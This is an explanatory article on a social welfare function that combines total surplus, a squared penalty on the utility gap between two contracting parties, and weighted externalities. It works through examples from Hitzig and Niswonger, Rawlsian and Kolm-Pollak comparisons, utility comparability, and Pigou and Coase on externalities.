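# Social welfare functions that combine total surplus, a penalty on utility gaps, and externalities

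## The welfare function and its three terms

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the utilities of everyone affected by an outcome into one number, so that a planner can rank outcomes from worst to best. The planner may be a government, a regulator or anyone else who has to choose for other people. The best-known rule simply adds the utilities up. A sum carries no information about who gets what, however, and economists have proposed many ways to mend that. One of them, for a case with two parties and some outsiders, is this:

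W = (u1 + u2) − β(u1 − u2)² + γu_r

Here u1 and u2 are the two parties' utilities, and u_r is the effect on outsiders. The weights β and γ, both zero or larger, express how much the planner cares about inequality between the parties and about outsiders, respectively. Hitzig and Niswonger, two economists then at Harvard, set out the function in *Bilateral Contracts and Social Welfare* (2022) as the goal of a government that regulates contracts, such as those between a worker and a firm. They kept it when they revised the paper and retitled it *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2023).

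### Basic definitions

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. How it is defined depends on the application. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives as examples the quantity of a resource that a person receives, the financial benefit of that resource, and, in health policy, quality-adjusted life years, which discount years of life in poor health. If utility is measured in quality-adjusted life years, a patient who gains four of them from a treatment has a utility of 4.

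Hitzig and Niswonger assume quasilinear utility, meaning that utility equals money plus the money value of everything else, so each extra dollar raises utility by one. A worker who earns $500 a week and would pay $300 for the health coverage that comes with the job has a utility of 800. If the firm raises pay by $50, the worker's utility rises to 850 and the firm's falls by 50. The sum of their utilities stays the same, but the difference between them changes by 100.

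Quasilinear utility also means that a dollar adds as much utility for a rich party as for a poor one. A planner who adds up utilities usually has a reason to help the poor, because an extra dollar adds more to their utility. Under quasilinear utility that reason no longer applies, so any concern about how the two parties divide the money must be included in the penalty term.

Total surplus, S, is the sum of the two parties' utilities, u1 + u2. *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, from the free economics textbook CORE Econ, has an example. Angela farms Bruno's land, and a new law limits her working day to four and a half hours unless both agree to a longer one. Under the contract Bruno offers, he gets 12 bushels of grain and Angela does no better than her fallback, the least she would accept. If Bruno's utility is the bushels he gets and Angela's is her gain over her fallback in bushels, their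 utilities are 12 and 0, and total surplus is 12. The two then negotiate an eight-hour day with a wage of 32 bushels. Bruno ends up with 14 bushels and Angela with the equivalent of 2 above her fallback, so total surplus rises to 16.

Their deal is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The earlier law was not one because it left Bruno 11 bushels worse off, while Angela gained the equivalent of 7.

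An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. In *Externalities*, Helbling (2017) uses pollution as the standard harmful case, as when a factory fouls a coast and hurts the tourist trade. He uses research as the standard beneficial case, because it adds to knowledge that other firms can use. For labor contracts, Hitzig and Niswonger use the example of health care, where the government may pay for a treatment that an employer's insurance doesn't cover.

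### Reading the formula

Hitzig and Niswonger label the three terms "efficiency", "equity" and "externality". The efficiency term is total surplus, in which a unit of utility counts the same whichever party receives it.

The equity term is −βD², where D = u1 − u2 is the utility gap and β is the equity weight. Because the gap is squared, the penalty is the same whichever party is ahead, and it grows faster than the gap. A gap of 2 gives a penalty of 4β, and a gap of 8 gives 64β. The penalty is zero when the two utilities are equal.

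The externality term is γu_r, where γ is the externality weight and u_r is the utility of outsiders, positive if they gain and negative if they lose. At γ = 1, a unit of utility for an outsider adds as much to W as a unit of total surplus. The utility gap does not include outsiders, so even if they are far poorer than both parties, their utility enters W only through γu_r.

Setting one or both weights to zero gives simpler functions, which the full one contains as special cases.

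| Weights | What remains of W | The planner's aim |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, γ = 0 | S | The largest total surplus |
| β = 0, γ > 0 | S + γu_r | Surplus, corrected for effects on outsiders |
| β > 0, γ = 0 | S − βD² | Surplus, traded against a smaller gap |
| β > 0, γ > 0 | S − βD² + γu_r | A compromise among all three |

Economists would find the first two rows familiar. In an appendix, Hitzig and Niswonger call the penalty, their equity term, "less standard" than the other two. They use it mainly because it keeps the exposition simple, and they treat it as a stand-in for a wider class of goals about how two parties should divide a surplus.

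*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) describes the more usual method, in which a planner who dislikes inequality passes each person's utility through a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root) and averages the results. Gains to people with little utility then count for more, but each person's contribution to the total still depends only on their own utility. The squared gap can't be split into a separate term for each person, because (u1 − u2)² = u1² − 2u1u2 + u2², and the middle term makes the social value of a gain to one party depend on how much the other party has. The penalty therefore expresses a concern with inequality itself, whereas the concave method gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

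Quadratic terms have precedents. In 2000, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels put a squared penalty on departures from equality into a model of what motivates individuals, and *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) borrows that term in its model of how people learn each other's values. These models describe how people behave, whereas W is a standard for judging outcomes. Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) is closer to W in purpose. It derives a quadratic function for society from axioms that allow for ex ante fairness, meaning fairness in people's prospects before uncertainty resolves.

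### The plain sum and the worst-off rule

Introductory courses usually teach two social welfare functions, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Efficiency and Equity* (2023) does. The utilitarian function is the sum of everyone's utilities, U1 + U2 + …, and the Rawlsian function is the minimum, min(U1, U2, …), so social welfare equals the utility of the worst-off member. The Rawlsian function is named somewhat loosely after the philosopher John Rawls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes, Rawls was concerned with people's shares of primary goods (things like liberties and income, which anyone needs whatever their plans) rather than their welfare. Rawls also endorsed a version that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

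The sum is W with both weights at zero. The worst-off rule is not a special case of W, but for two parties it is a near relative. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the distance between them:

min(u1, u2) = (S − |D|)/2

Ranking outcomes by the worse-off party's utility is therefore the same as ranking them by S − |D|. Like S − βD², this starts from total surplus and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The worst-off rule subtracts the gap one for one, while W squares the gap and leaves the rate, β, open. The two penalties are equal when the gap is 1/β. W penalizes smaller gaps less than the worst-off rule does and larger gaps more, even though the worst-off rule has a reputation as the extreme egalitarian option. Because W's penalty is so harsh at large gaps, it can count against a change that hurts nobody, which is the main objection to it.

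### Comparing (10, 2) with (5, 5)

Suppose outcome A gives the two parties utilities of 10 and 2, outcome B gives them 5 each, and outsiders are unaffected. Neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, since party 1 does better under A and party 2 does better under B.

Under A, total surplus is 12 and the gap is 8, so W = 12 − 64β. Under B, total surplus is 10 and there is no gap, so W = 10 whatever the equity weight. B scores higher when 12 − 64β < 10, that is, when

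β > 2/64 = 1/32

A planner who adds up utilities picks A, by 12 to 10, while one who follows the worst-off rule picks B, by 5 to 2. For a planner who uses W, the choice depends on β. B scores 10, while A scores 11.36 at β = 0.01 and 8.8 at β = 0.05. At β = 1/32 the two outcomes tie, so they lie on the same isowelfare curve, the term MIT OpenCourseWare uses for a set of utility distributions among which society is indifferent.

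The threshold of 1/32 depends on the utilities in this example. If every utility doubles, A gives (20, 4) and B gives (10, 10). A then scores 24 − 256β against B's 20, so B wins once β exceeds 1/64. The threshold falls because the extra surplus under A has doubled but the penalty has quadrupled. With β fixed, a planner who uses W therefore tolerates less inequality as the stakes rise. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) states a pattern of this kind as an axiom, requiring that if an unequal outcome beats a fully equal one, it must still win after both shrink in the same proportion. S − βD² satisfies this axiom. Measuring the same utilities in half-dollars instead of dollars also doubles every number, so a value of β means little unless the unit is stated.

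Now add an outsider who gains 3 under A and nothing under B. A's score becomes 12 − 64β + 3γ and B's stays at 10, so B wins only when

β > (2 + 3γ)/64

At γ = 0 this is the old threshold of 1/32. At γ = 1, where the outsider's gain counts in full, the threshold is 5/64, two and a half times as high, and at γ = 2 it is 1/8. The threshold rises because the outsider's gain is a further reason to accept the gap, so the planner must dislike inequality more to reject A. If the outsider loses 3 under A instead, the threshold falls to (2 − 3γ)/64 and reaches zero at γ = 2/3. For any larger γ, the planner rejects A even with no concern for the gap.

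### Comparing utilities across people

All of these rules assume that a planner can compare one person's utility with another's. Kenneth Arrow, who shaped the modern theory of collective choice in the 1950s, thought that such a comparison "has no meaning". Most later theorists have been more willing to allow comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains which kind each rule needs. The sum needs comparable units, because the planner has to know whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The worst-off rule needs comparable levels, because the planner has to know who is worse off. W needs comparable units to measure changes in total surplus and comparable levels to measure the gap.

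The example of Angela and Bruno shows that whether a law raises W can depend on the level from which utility is counted. The law lowered total surplus by 4 bushels, however Angela's utility is counted, and narrowed the utility gap. If her utility is counted from her fallback under the new law, the utilities of Bruno and Angela went from (23, −7) to (12, 0). The gap shrank from 30 to 12, so the law raises W if β is above 4/756, or 1/189. One could just as well count her utility from where she stood before the law. The utilities then go from (23, 0) to (12, 7) and the gap shrinks from 23 to 5, so the law raises W only if β is above 4/504, or 1/126. A planner whose β lies between 1/189 and 1/126 would approve of the law on the first count and reject it on the second, even though what Angela and Bruno eat and how long Angela works are the same on both.

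## How the penalty on the utility gap works

### What one more unit is worth

The penalty makes the value of a gain depend on who receives it. Suppose party 1 is ahead, so that the gap D = u1 − u2 is positive. A small gain for party 1 raises total surplus but also widens the gap, which increases the penalty. The same gain for party 2 raises total surplus just as much and narrows the gap. The derivatives of W give the weight that each party's gain carries:

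Better-off party: 1 − 2βD

Worse-off party: 1 + 2βD

With β = 0.05 and a gap of 4, the better-off party's weight is 0.6 and the worse-off party's is 1.4, so one more unit for the worse-off party adds as much to W as 2.33 units for the better-off party. At a gap of zero both weights are 1, so a small gain to either party changes W by the same amount as it changes the plain sum. The better-off party's weight falls to zero at a gap of 1/(2β), which is 10 in this example, and is negative at larger gaps. The main objection to W is based on this negative weight.

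These weights hold for small changes, because the gap itself moves as the gains arrive. If t units pass from the better-off party to the worse-off one, total surplus stays the same, the gap changes by 2t, and W rises by

β[D² − (D − 2t)²] = 4βt(D − t)

If the gap starts at 4 and β = 0.05, the first unit transferred adds 0.6 to W and the second adds 0.2. The parties are then equal, so a third unit would lower W by 0.2.

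Most real transfers lose something, for example to administration. The weights determine how large a loss the planner would accept, and that loss shrinks as the gap narrows. At a gap of 4, the weights are 0.6 for party 1 and 1.4 for party 2, so taking a little from party 1 raises W as long as at least 43% of it (0.6/1.4) reaches party 2. At a gap of 1, the weights are 0.9 and 1.1, and at least 82% has to reach party 2.

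### From two people to many

For two people, the squared gap is the variance in another form. The mean utility is S/2, and each party stands D/2 away from it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it equals D²/4. With γ = 0, it follows that

W/2 = mean − 2β × variance

For example, the outcome (10, 2) has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, which gives 6 − 32β. This is half of its value under W, 12 − 64β.

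This suggests extending W to a larger group by subtracting 2β times the variance from the mean utility. Each person's weight is then proportional to 1 − 4β(u − mean), so people below the mean count for more than in a plain average, and people above it count for less. The economist Giuseppe Lanza and a co-author prove that two wide classes of inequality indices have a dividing line of this kind, where raising an income below the line reduces inequality and raising one above it increases inequality. For the variance, the line is the mean.

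The extension has a drawback that appears only with more than two people. Suppose four people have utilities of 2, 6, 20 and 24. Moving one unit from the second person to the first lowers the variance by 1.5, and so does moving one unit from the fourth to the third. The reduction depends on the distance between the giver and the receiver, which is 4 in both cases, and not on whether the pair is near the bottom or the top. The weights fall along a straight line as utility rises, so any two people who are 4 apart differ in weight by the same amount.

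Many people would think the transfer at the bottom is more urgent. A planner who adds up the square roots of utilities values it about fourteen times as much as the transfer at the top.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, report a theorem that shows what a planner might use in place of the variance. They consider groups of three or more and impose five conditions:

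- The ranking treats everyone alike.
- It favors any change that helps someone and hurts no one.
- Tiny changes in utility never make it jump.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it.
- Adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves it unchanged.

Only the Kolm-Pollak rules satisfy all five conditions. These rules add up −e^(−ku) over everyone, where a larger k penalizes inequality more heavily, and they include the plain sum as a limiting case. The mean-variance rule breaks the second condition when someone is far enough above the mean. It also breaks the fourth, because the utilities of unaffected people change the mean, which changes everyone else's weight.

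Under a Kolm-Pollak rule, a unit for the worse-off of two people is worth e^(kD) units for the better-off one, where D is the gap between them. Setting k = 4β makes this rate match W's as the gap approaches zero. With β = 0.05, the Kolm-Pollak rate at a gap of 4 is 2.23, close to W's 2.33, but at a gap of 8 it is 4.95, while W's is 9. The squared penalty is therefore a fair approximation to the better-behaved Kolm-Pollak rule when gaps are well below 1/(2β), but a poor one as they approach it.

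### Alternatives to the squared gap

A quadratic function is mathematically convenient, but Epstein and Segal also derive one from axioms about lotteries. Two of their axioms concern lotteries p and q that society ranks as equally good. The first requires society to be indifferent between a one-third chance of p with a two-thirds chance of q and a two-thirds chance of p with a one-third chance of q. The second, their central axiom, requires society to strictly prefer an even mixture to either lottery whenever some people prefer p and others prefer q. Together with standard conditions, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

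The theorem also requires welfare to rise whenever anyone's utility rises. W meets this requirement only where the gap is below 1/(2β), so the theorem supports W only in that range, which is also where W comes close to a Kolm-Pollak rule. Even there, W is just one member of the quadratic family.

A planner could instead penalize the gap itself and use S − b|D|, with b between 0 and 1. The better-off party's weight is then 1 − b and the worse-off party's is 1 + b, whatever the size of the gap. At b = 0.4, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4, the same as W's at a gap of 4. A clear advantage is that the better-off party's weight can never turn negative.

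A drawback of making the penalty proportional to the gap is that transfers become all-or-nothing. With b = 0.4, the planner would keep transferring until the parties were equal, as long as less than 57% was lost on the way. If the loss were 60%, the planner would transfer nothing, even from a very rich party to a very poor one. Under the squared penalty, the acceptable loss depends on the gap, so the planner usually transfers something but stops before the parties are equal.

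The Gini coefficient extends the absolute penalty to many people. *Inequality Measurement* defines it as the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of incomes, divided by 2n² times the mean, where n is the number of people. If this formula is applied to utilities, then for two people the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini) equals half of S − |D|/2, which uses the absolute penalty with b = 1/2.

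Neither penalty has to aim at equality. Hitzig and Niswonger point out that their analysis would hardly change if the regulator preferred some other division. Let α be the share of the surplus that the worker should receive, and write U_f and U_w for the utilities of the firm and the worker. The penalty becomes

β(αU_f − (1 − α)U_w)²

In their notation, α multiplies the worker's utility, so it is the firm's share. The expression in parentheses equals αS − U_w, the amount by which the worker falls short of the target. Suppose α = 0.4 and the surplus is 10. A split of 6 for the firm and 4 for the worker has no penalty, while an equal split has a penalty of β. At α = 1/2, the formula gives βD²/4, so β must be four times as large to match the original penalty.

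An uneven target suits a planner who thinks the parties have unequal claims, perhaps because one of them put in more money or took more risk. Divorce law offers a parallel. Hitzig and Niswonger mention that courts in 28 American states divide a couple's assets "equitably" if there is no premarital contract, and that Massachusetts law lists factors for judges to weigh. But with an uneven target, the penalty applies even when the parties are equal. With α = 0.4, a planner who finds them at (5, 5) would want to move money from the worker to the firm. The formula does not determine α, so the planner has to defend the choice on other grounds.

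Lawmakers often have no exact split in mind and object only when a deal is lopsided enough. Hitzig and Niswonger suggest representing this with a band of acceptable utility ratios. For example, the regulator might accept any contract that gives the worker between half and twice the firm's utility and object to the rest. In their sketch, the penalty depends only on whether the ratio is within the band, so a split just outside it is as bad as one far outside. Narrowing a very wide gap would therefore not reduce the penalty unless the ratio reached the edge of the band. A penalty based on the squared distance to the nearest edge would fix this.

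Hitzig and Niswonger think a target range is closer to how lawmakers behave, but they use a single target because it is the hardest case. They want to know which goals a regulator can achieve with limited tools, and a regulator who can reach one exact split can also reach a range that contains it.

### What the gap requires of the utility scale

The equity weight β has a unit, which is "per dollar" if utility is in dollars, so a planner who switches to cents must divide β by 100 to keep the same ranking of outcomes. For example, at β = 1/40, W is 12 − 64/40 = 10.4 for (10, 2) and 10 for (5, 5), so (10, 2) ranks higher. If the same utilities are measured in a unit one-tenth the size, the outcomes become (100, 20) and (50, 50). With β still at 1/40, W is 120 − 160 = −40 for the first and 100 for the second, so the ranking flips although nothing has changed for either party. Dividing β by 10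 changes the scores to 104 and 100, which restores the original ranking.

Changing the starting point of one party's utility scale can change the ranking of outcomes in a way that no adjustment of β can undo. Adding 8 to party 2's scale turns (10, 2) into (10, 10) and (5, 5) into (5, 13), so the unequal outcome becomes equal and the equal one unequal. On the original scale, a planner with β above 1/32 prefers the second outcome, but on the new scale the first scores higher at every β. The plain sum still ranks the first outcome higher, by 20 to 18 instead of 12 to 10. Adding 8 to both parties' scales doesn't change the penalized ranking, because each outcome's gap stays the same and its score rises by 16.

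W therefore needs a unit of fixed size as well as comparable units and levels. The only freedom left is to add the same constant to everyone's utility. Blackorby and Bossert call this "translation-scale full comparability". The simpler rules need less:

| Rule | Add a different constant to each party's scale | Add the same constant to both | Multiply both by the same positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
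| Plain sum, S | Ranking stays | Ranking stays | Ranking stays |
| Worst-off rule | Ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking stays |
| Absolute gap, S − b\|D\| | Ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking stays |
| Squared gap, S − βD² | Ranking can change | Ranking stays | Ranking can change unless β changes too |

The plain sum needs only comparable units because a constant added to one party's scale adds the same amount to every outcome's score, so their ranking doesn't change. Conversely, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that if a planner can compare units but not levels, the sum is the only rule available that treats everyone alike and favors any change that benefits everyone.

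The proof, credited to the mathematician John Milnor, can be illustrated with two outcomes that have the same sum, (10, 2) and (5, 7). Since the rule treats the parties alike, (10, 2) is as good as (2, 10). Subtracting 2 from party 1's scale and 7 from party 2's is allowed because levels carry no information, and it turns (2, 10) into (0, 3) and (5, 7) into (3, 0). These are mirror images, so the rule must rank them as equally good. It must then rank (2, 10), and therefore (10, 2), as equal to (5, 7). But any penalty on the gap would rank (5, 7) higher, because its gap is 2 and the gap in (10, 2) is 8, so a planner who cannot compare levels cannot penalize inequality of utility.

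Another of their theorems bears on the choice between the squared and the absolute gap. Suppose that utility levels and units are both comparable between people but the size of the unit is arbitrary, so that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number must not affect the ranking. For two people, and with two further mild conditions, the only possible rules apply one pair of fixed weights when party 1 is ahead and another pair when party 2 is ahead. If the rule must also treat the parties alike, it reduces to S − b|D|, with b between −1 and 1, where a negative b rewards inequality. A planner who squares the gap must therefore assume that the unit of utility is not arbitrary, which the absolute gap does not require.

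### How a planner might compare utilities

*Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) surveys several methods that economists have proposed for comparing utility between people. One method uses the smallest difference a person can notice as the common unit. If a worker can tell ten steps apart between two contracts and an employer only five, the worker's stake counts as twice as large.

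Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, early writers on game theory, objected to this method with an example about two voters and two candidates. One voter cares about a single issue and sorts all politicians into those for it and those against it. The other can rank 98 other politicians between the two candidates. By the count of noticeable steps, the second voter's preference is 99 times as strong, but the single-issue voter may well care more.

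Another method is to ask someone to imagine being each of the people concerned and to say, for example, whether they would rather be the worker under this contract or the employer under that one. The answers rank the positions, which gives the planner comparable levels. They don't show how much better one position is than another, so they are enough for the worst-off rule but not for W. D'Aspremont adds that such a ranking still expresses one person's point of view, and that a planner would need a reason to treat it as everyone's.

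Money is the most practical candidate. Arthur Pigou limited welfare economics to the part of welfare that people can relate, directly or indirectly, to the "measuring rod of money". Measuring utility in dollars gives β a fixed meaning, and under quasilinear utility each party's utility is already in dollars. The planner still has to assume whether a dollar does as much for one party as for the other. The planner also has to set the zero point by deciding what to count on each side before saying, for example, that a worker is $200 behind a firm.

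### What the two numbers should measure

The most basic choice is whether to measure the gap in money or in well-being. Sattinger (2019) notes that two classic measures of inequality, by Hugh Dalton and Anthony Atkinson, depend only on incomes, and that Amartya Sen suggested using utilities in Atkinson's measure instead. Two workers who earn the same may still have a large gap in well-being if one is in constant pain.

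Money is the more practical measure because a regulator can observe it and the parties can transfer it. A rule that depended on how a worker felt would be hard to write and easy to abuse. But well-being is more plausibly what ultimately matters, since people want money mostly for what it does for their lives. A regulator who sets general rules for wages may reasonably use money as a proxy for well-being. Money is a much weaker proxy in health care, where people with the same income can have very different needs.

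Well-being can also be misleading, as in an example from Sen that d'Aspremont retells. A rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person has 4. A redistributive tax changes these to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist has a utility of 10 and a miserable pedestrian has 4. The motorcyclist falls into a ditch, the pedestrian finds this hilarious, and the utilities again become 8 and 7.

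In both stories total surplus rises from 14 to 15 and the gap falls from 6 to 1. The accident therefore raises W by the same amount as the tax, at every β. Any other rule based only on utilities also treats the two alike. Most people would want to know where the pedestrian's gain came from before they counted it. One reply is to keep the formula and put better numbers into it. As d'Aspremont and Gevers stress, the numbers that a planner combines need not be utilities, and could also be indicators of what people are able to do and be, of life expectancy, or of opportunities. Spite would then no longer count as a benefit, although the planner would have to defend the choice of indicator.

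The planner must also decide whether to compare what the parties have in total or only what they gain from the deal. Suppose that a worker has $400 from other sources, a firm has $1,000, and a contract between them creates a surplus of $100. Equal gains would mean $50 each. Equal totals would mean $750 each, so the worker would gain $350 and the firm would lose $250, and the firm would refuse the contract if it were free to.

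Hitzig and Niswonger consider this kind of outside income in an appendix. They find that it changes the payment the regulator should aim for but doesn't make the goal harder to achieve in their model. Each extra dollar the firm has from elsewhere raises the equalizing payment to the worker by 50 cents. They also note that outside income may affect limits on how much a party can pay, and the model leaves out those limits.

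Counting only gains from the deal limits contract law to the relationship it governs and leaves wider inequalities to taxes and benefits. It also avoids the strange result that a worker's fair wage depends on whether the employer recently inherited money. Those who would count totals can answer that a contract between a billionaire and a pauper does not become equal because each gains $50. They can add that each side's gain depends on what it could fall back on without the deal, and that a weak fallback may result from injustice. When the law limited Angela's working day, her fallback improved, so her measured gain from the same contract would have shrunk.

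The last choice arises because one of the parties may not be a person. Blackorby and Bossert use "utility" to mean individual well-being, and they say the term could extend to sentient animals, since they have experiences. A firm has no experiences, and Hitzig and Niswonger use "utility" to mean the firm's profit, which goes to its owners.

Suppose a contract brings a worker $1,000 and a firm $10,000. The gap is $9,000, and raising the worker's pay would reduce the penalty. But if the firm has 1,000 equal owners, each gains $10, which is $990 less than the worker. A planner who compared the worker with a typical owner would want to lower the worker's pay.

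The easiest argument for treating the firm as a single party is that it bargains as one. On this view, the gap shows whether the terms of a deal are fair, however many people are on each side. A regulator who writes one rule for thousands of contracts could also hardly look up the shareholders. The argument for counting shareholders individually is that only people can be well or badly off, and some shareholders are pensioners of modest means. But a planner who takes that view must add up each owner's gains across all the firm's contracts. If the firm has 500 such workers, each owner gains $5,000 in total and is ahead of every worker after all.

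## How the externality term works

When two parties bargain freely and a change to their deal would help one more than it hurts the other, the one who gains can compensate the other and leave both better off. They therefore keep changing the deal until their total surplus is as large as they can make it. A third party who gains or loses from the deal has no influence on it, because the third party neither pays nor receives anything. The externality term, γu_r, adds these effects to the planner's calculation.

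Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* gives several examples. A lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbor's fields. If the neighbor is the landowner's tenant, the rent can adjust to compensate for the damage. Otherwise, the harm goes uncompensated because the two have no contract with each other.

Pigou concluded that changing the contract between two parties cannot fix a harm to a third, and that the state should instead use taxes and "bounties", or subsidies. The first claim is too strong if the state can set the contract's terms, since a law requiring employers to provide more health coverage changes a contract to benefit outsiders.

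### A contract over health benefits

Hitzig and Niswonger's main example shows how much the externality term changes a deal. A firm and a worker agree on pay, c, and on a level of health benefits, q. The worker's preferred level is θ, and R is the revenue they produce together. Their utilities are:

Firm: R − q² − c

Worker: c − (q − θ)²

The firm's cost rises at an increasing rate as benefits increase, and the worker loses more the further q is from θ. Outsiders gain q because the public pays for some of the care that the employer's plan leaves out.

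Suppose the planner has no concern for the gap, so β = 0. Pay cancels out when the two utilities are added, which leaves

S = R − q² − (q − θ)²

As q rises, total surplus changes at the rate 2θ − 4q. This reaches zero at q = θ/2, the level the parties choose on their own. The planner maximizes S + γq, which changes at the rate 2θ − 4q + γ, so the planner's optimum is

q = θ/2 + γ/4

With R = 2, θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, the planner raises benefits from 0.4 to 0.5.

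| | Parties' choice, q = 0.4 | Planner's choice, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost of benefits | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Worker's loss from missing θ | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total surplus, S | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Weighted outside gain, γq | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| W | 1.84 | 1.86 |

The parties lose 0.02, and the weighted gain to outsiders is 0.04. This two-to-one ratio holds at any γ in this model. The parties lose almost nothing from the first small increase in benefits, because they start at the level that suits them best, but they lose as much from the last one as it adds to the externality term.

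If the law let them, the parties would cut benefits from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise pay by 0.08, and each would gain 0.01. Hitzig and Niswonger argue more generally that the planner's optimum is off the parties' Pareto frontier, the set of deals that neither can improve on without hurting the other. A regulator that cares about outsiders therefore has to limit which contracts it enforces, for example by requiring minimum benefits.

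The planner adds the same γ/4 for every worker, including one who wants no coverage, because the model assumes that each unit of coverage helps outsiders by the same amount. If each additional unit saved the public less than the one before, the planner would add less for workers who already wanted a lot of coverage.

### Pigou's subsidy and Coase's bargain

Because benefits help outsiders, the remedy here is a subsidy. It is the counterpart of Pigou's remedy for a harm, usually described as a tax equal to the damage. If the state pays γ for each unit of q, the parties maximize S + γq, as the planner does, and choose q = 0.5. The state doesn't need to know θ, because each worker and firm adjust the subsidized level to their own case, whereas a single required level would suit only some workers.

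Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that economists had been too quick to tax whoever seemed to cause a harm. In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and trample the crops. Stopping the cattle protects the farmer but harms the rancher, so the aim is to avoid the larger harm.

Suppose the rancher has two steers and a third would destroy $3 worth of the farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for damage, adding the steer means paying the farmer $3. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to keep the steer away, so adding it means giving up that money. The third steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so as long as bargaining is free, the size of the herd does not depend on who is liable.

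Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple tax would not. In another of Coase's cases, a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, so the farmer makes $2. A larger herd would do $3 of damage to the crop. A rancher who had to pay for the damage could offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty, and both would be better off. A $3 tax on the rancher would be based on a harm that the farmer could avoid at a cost of $2, so it might keep the herd too small.

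Economists still argue about what Coase's result establishes, and Medema (2020) reviews the controversy in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*. But the result clearly concerns the total value produced, not how people share it. The liability rule determines whether the farmer or the rancher pays, which would matter to a planner with a positive β.

Coase recognized that bargaining has costs in practice, since people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Smoke from a factory may affect a vast number of people, and Coase accepted that direct regulation might work better in such cases. The health example has the same problem. If each unit of coverage saved taxpayers a dollar, and they could all bargain with the firm and the worker at no cost, they would pay for benefits to rise to θ/2 + 1/4, or 0.65. But no taxpayer has enough at stake in one worker's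 contract to start such a negotiation.

### Choosing the externality weight

A planner would also choose the bargained level of 0.65 at γ = 1. Setting γ = 1 counts outsiders in full if all utilities are in the same unit, and choosing a different γ requires justification.

The model measures the outside gain in units of coverage and the parties' utilities in money, so γ may include the exchange rate between them. A γ of 0.4 could mean that each unit of coverage saves the public 40 cents and the planner gives taxpayers the same weight as the parties. It could also mean that each unit saves a dollar and the planner gives taxpayers only 40% of that weight. The formula alone does not distinguish between these very different moral positions.

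The number of outsiders can cause a similar confusion. If 1,000 neighbors each lose $1, the total loss is $1,000 and the average loss is $1. A planner who uses the average for u_r needs a γ of 1,000 to count the neighbors' losses in full.

γ might also differ from 1 for substantive reasons. A national government might give foreigners less weight than citizens. It might give outsiders more weight if they are much poorer than the parties, although a fixed γ gives every outsider the same weight, however poor they are. Taxes that discourage work cost society more than they raise, which is a reason to value a dollar of public savings at more than a dollar.

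If the planner can move money, any weight γ other than 1 gives it a reason to keep transferring money between the parties and outsiders without limit. If γ = 0.4 and all utilities are in dollars, taking a dollar from outsiders and splitting it equally between the parties raises W by 60 cents, and so does every further dollar. With γ above 1, the planner would want to take money from the parties instead. Hitzig and Niswonger avoid this problem by assuming that the government cannot pay the parties or collect money from them. That assumption also rules out Pigou's subsidy, so a planner who wants to use such a subsidy should be able to justify any γ other than 1.

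### Why the penalty leaves outsiders out

W's equity penalty does not include outsiders' utilities. With one outsider, a planner could instead add up the squared gaps between all three pairs of people. The table compares the two penalties for outcomes that each total 10. The third number in each outcome is the outsider's utility.

| Outcome | Penalty on the parties' gap | Penalty on all three gaps |
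|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 0) | 0 | 50β |
| (4, 4, 2) | 0 | 8β |
| (5, 3, 2) | 4β | 14β |

At γ = 1, W ranks the first two outcomes as equally good, even though the second is much more equal. It ranks the third below the first, because moving 2 units from one party to the outsider opens a gap between the parties. With the three-gap penalty, both transfers count as large improvements. Anyone who objects to inequality wherever it occurs will find W's ranking hard to accept.

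The case for W's narrower penalty depends on what u_r = 0 means. In the health example, u_r measures a contract's effect on outsiders, not their overall standard of living, so an outsider at 0 may be well off and unaffected by the contract. If the parties' utilities also measure gains from the contract, the three-gap penalty can block contracts that harm no one. A contract that gives two people 5 each and affects nobody else would score 10 − 50β, against 0 for no contract. At any β above 1/5, the planner would forbid it because the outsider didn't share in the gains.

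The three-gap penalty makes sense only if all three numbers measure people's overall well-being, which a regulator of contracts rarely knows for everyone a contract might affect.

### When inequality itself harms outsiders

The equity penalty and the externality term overlap if inequality itself has side effects. Thurow's *The Income Distribution as a Pure Public Good* (1971) treats the distribution of income as something everyone in a society shares, like clean air. Støstad's thesis *Inequality as an Externality* (2023), whose first chapter is joint work with Frank Cowell, develops the idea for tax policy.

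Suppose inequality leads to more crime, and someone's bike is stolen as a result. The owner is worse off even if they are entirely selfish and have no views about fairness. People affect inequality through their choices about work, but they have little reason to consider how this changes other people's risk of theft. Inequality is then an externality in the ordinary sense, so even a planner who cares only about efficiency has a reason to reduce it.

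In W, this kind of harm can enter through u_r. Suppose that outsiders gain q from the worker's benefits but lose kD² because of the gap between the parties, where k measures the damage. Substituting u_r = q − kD² gives

W = S − (β + γk)D² + γq

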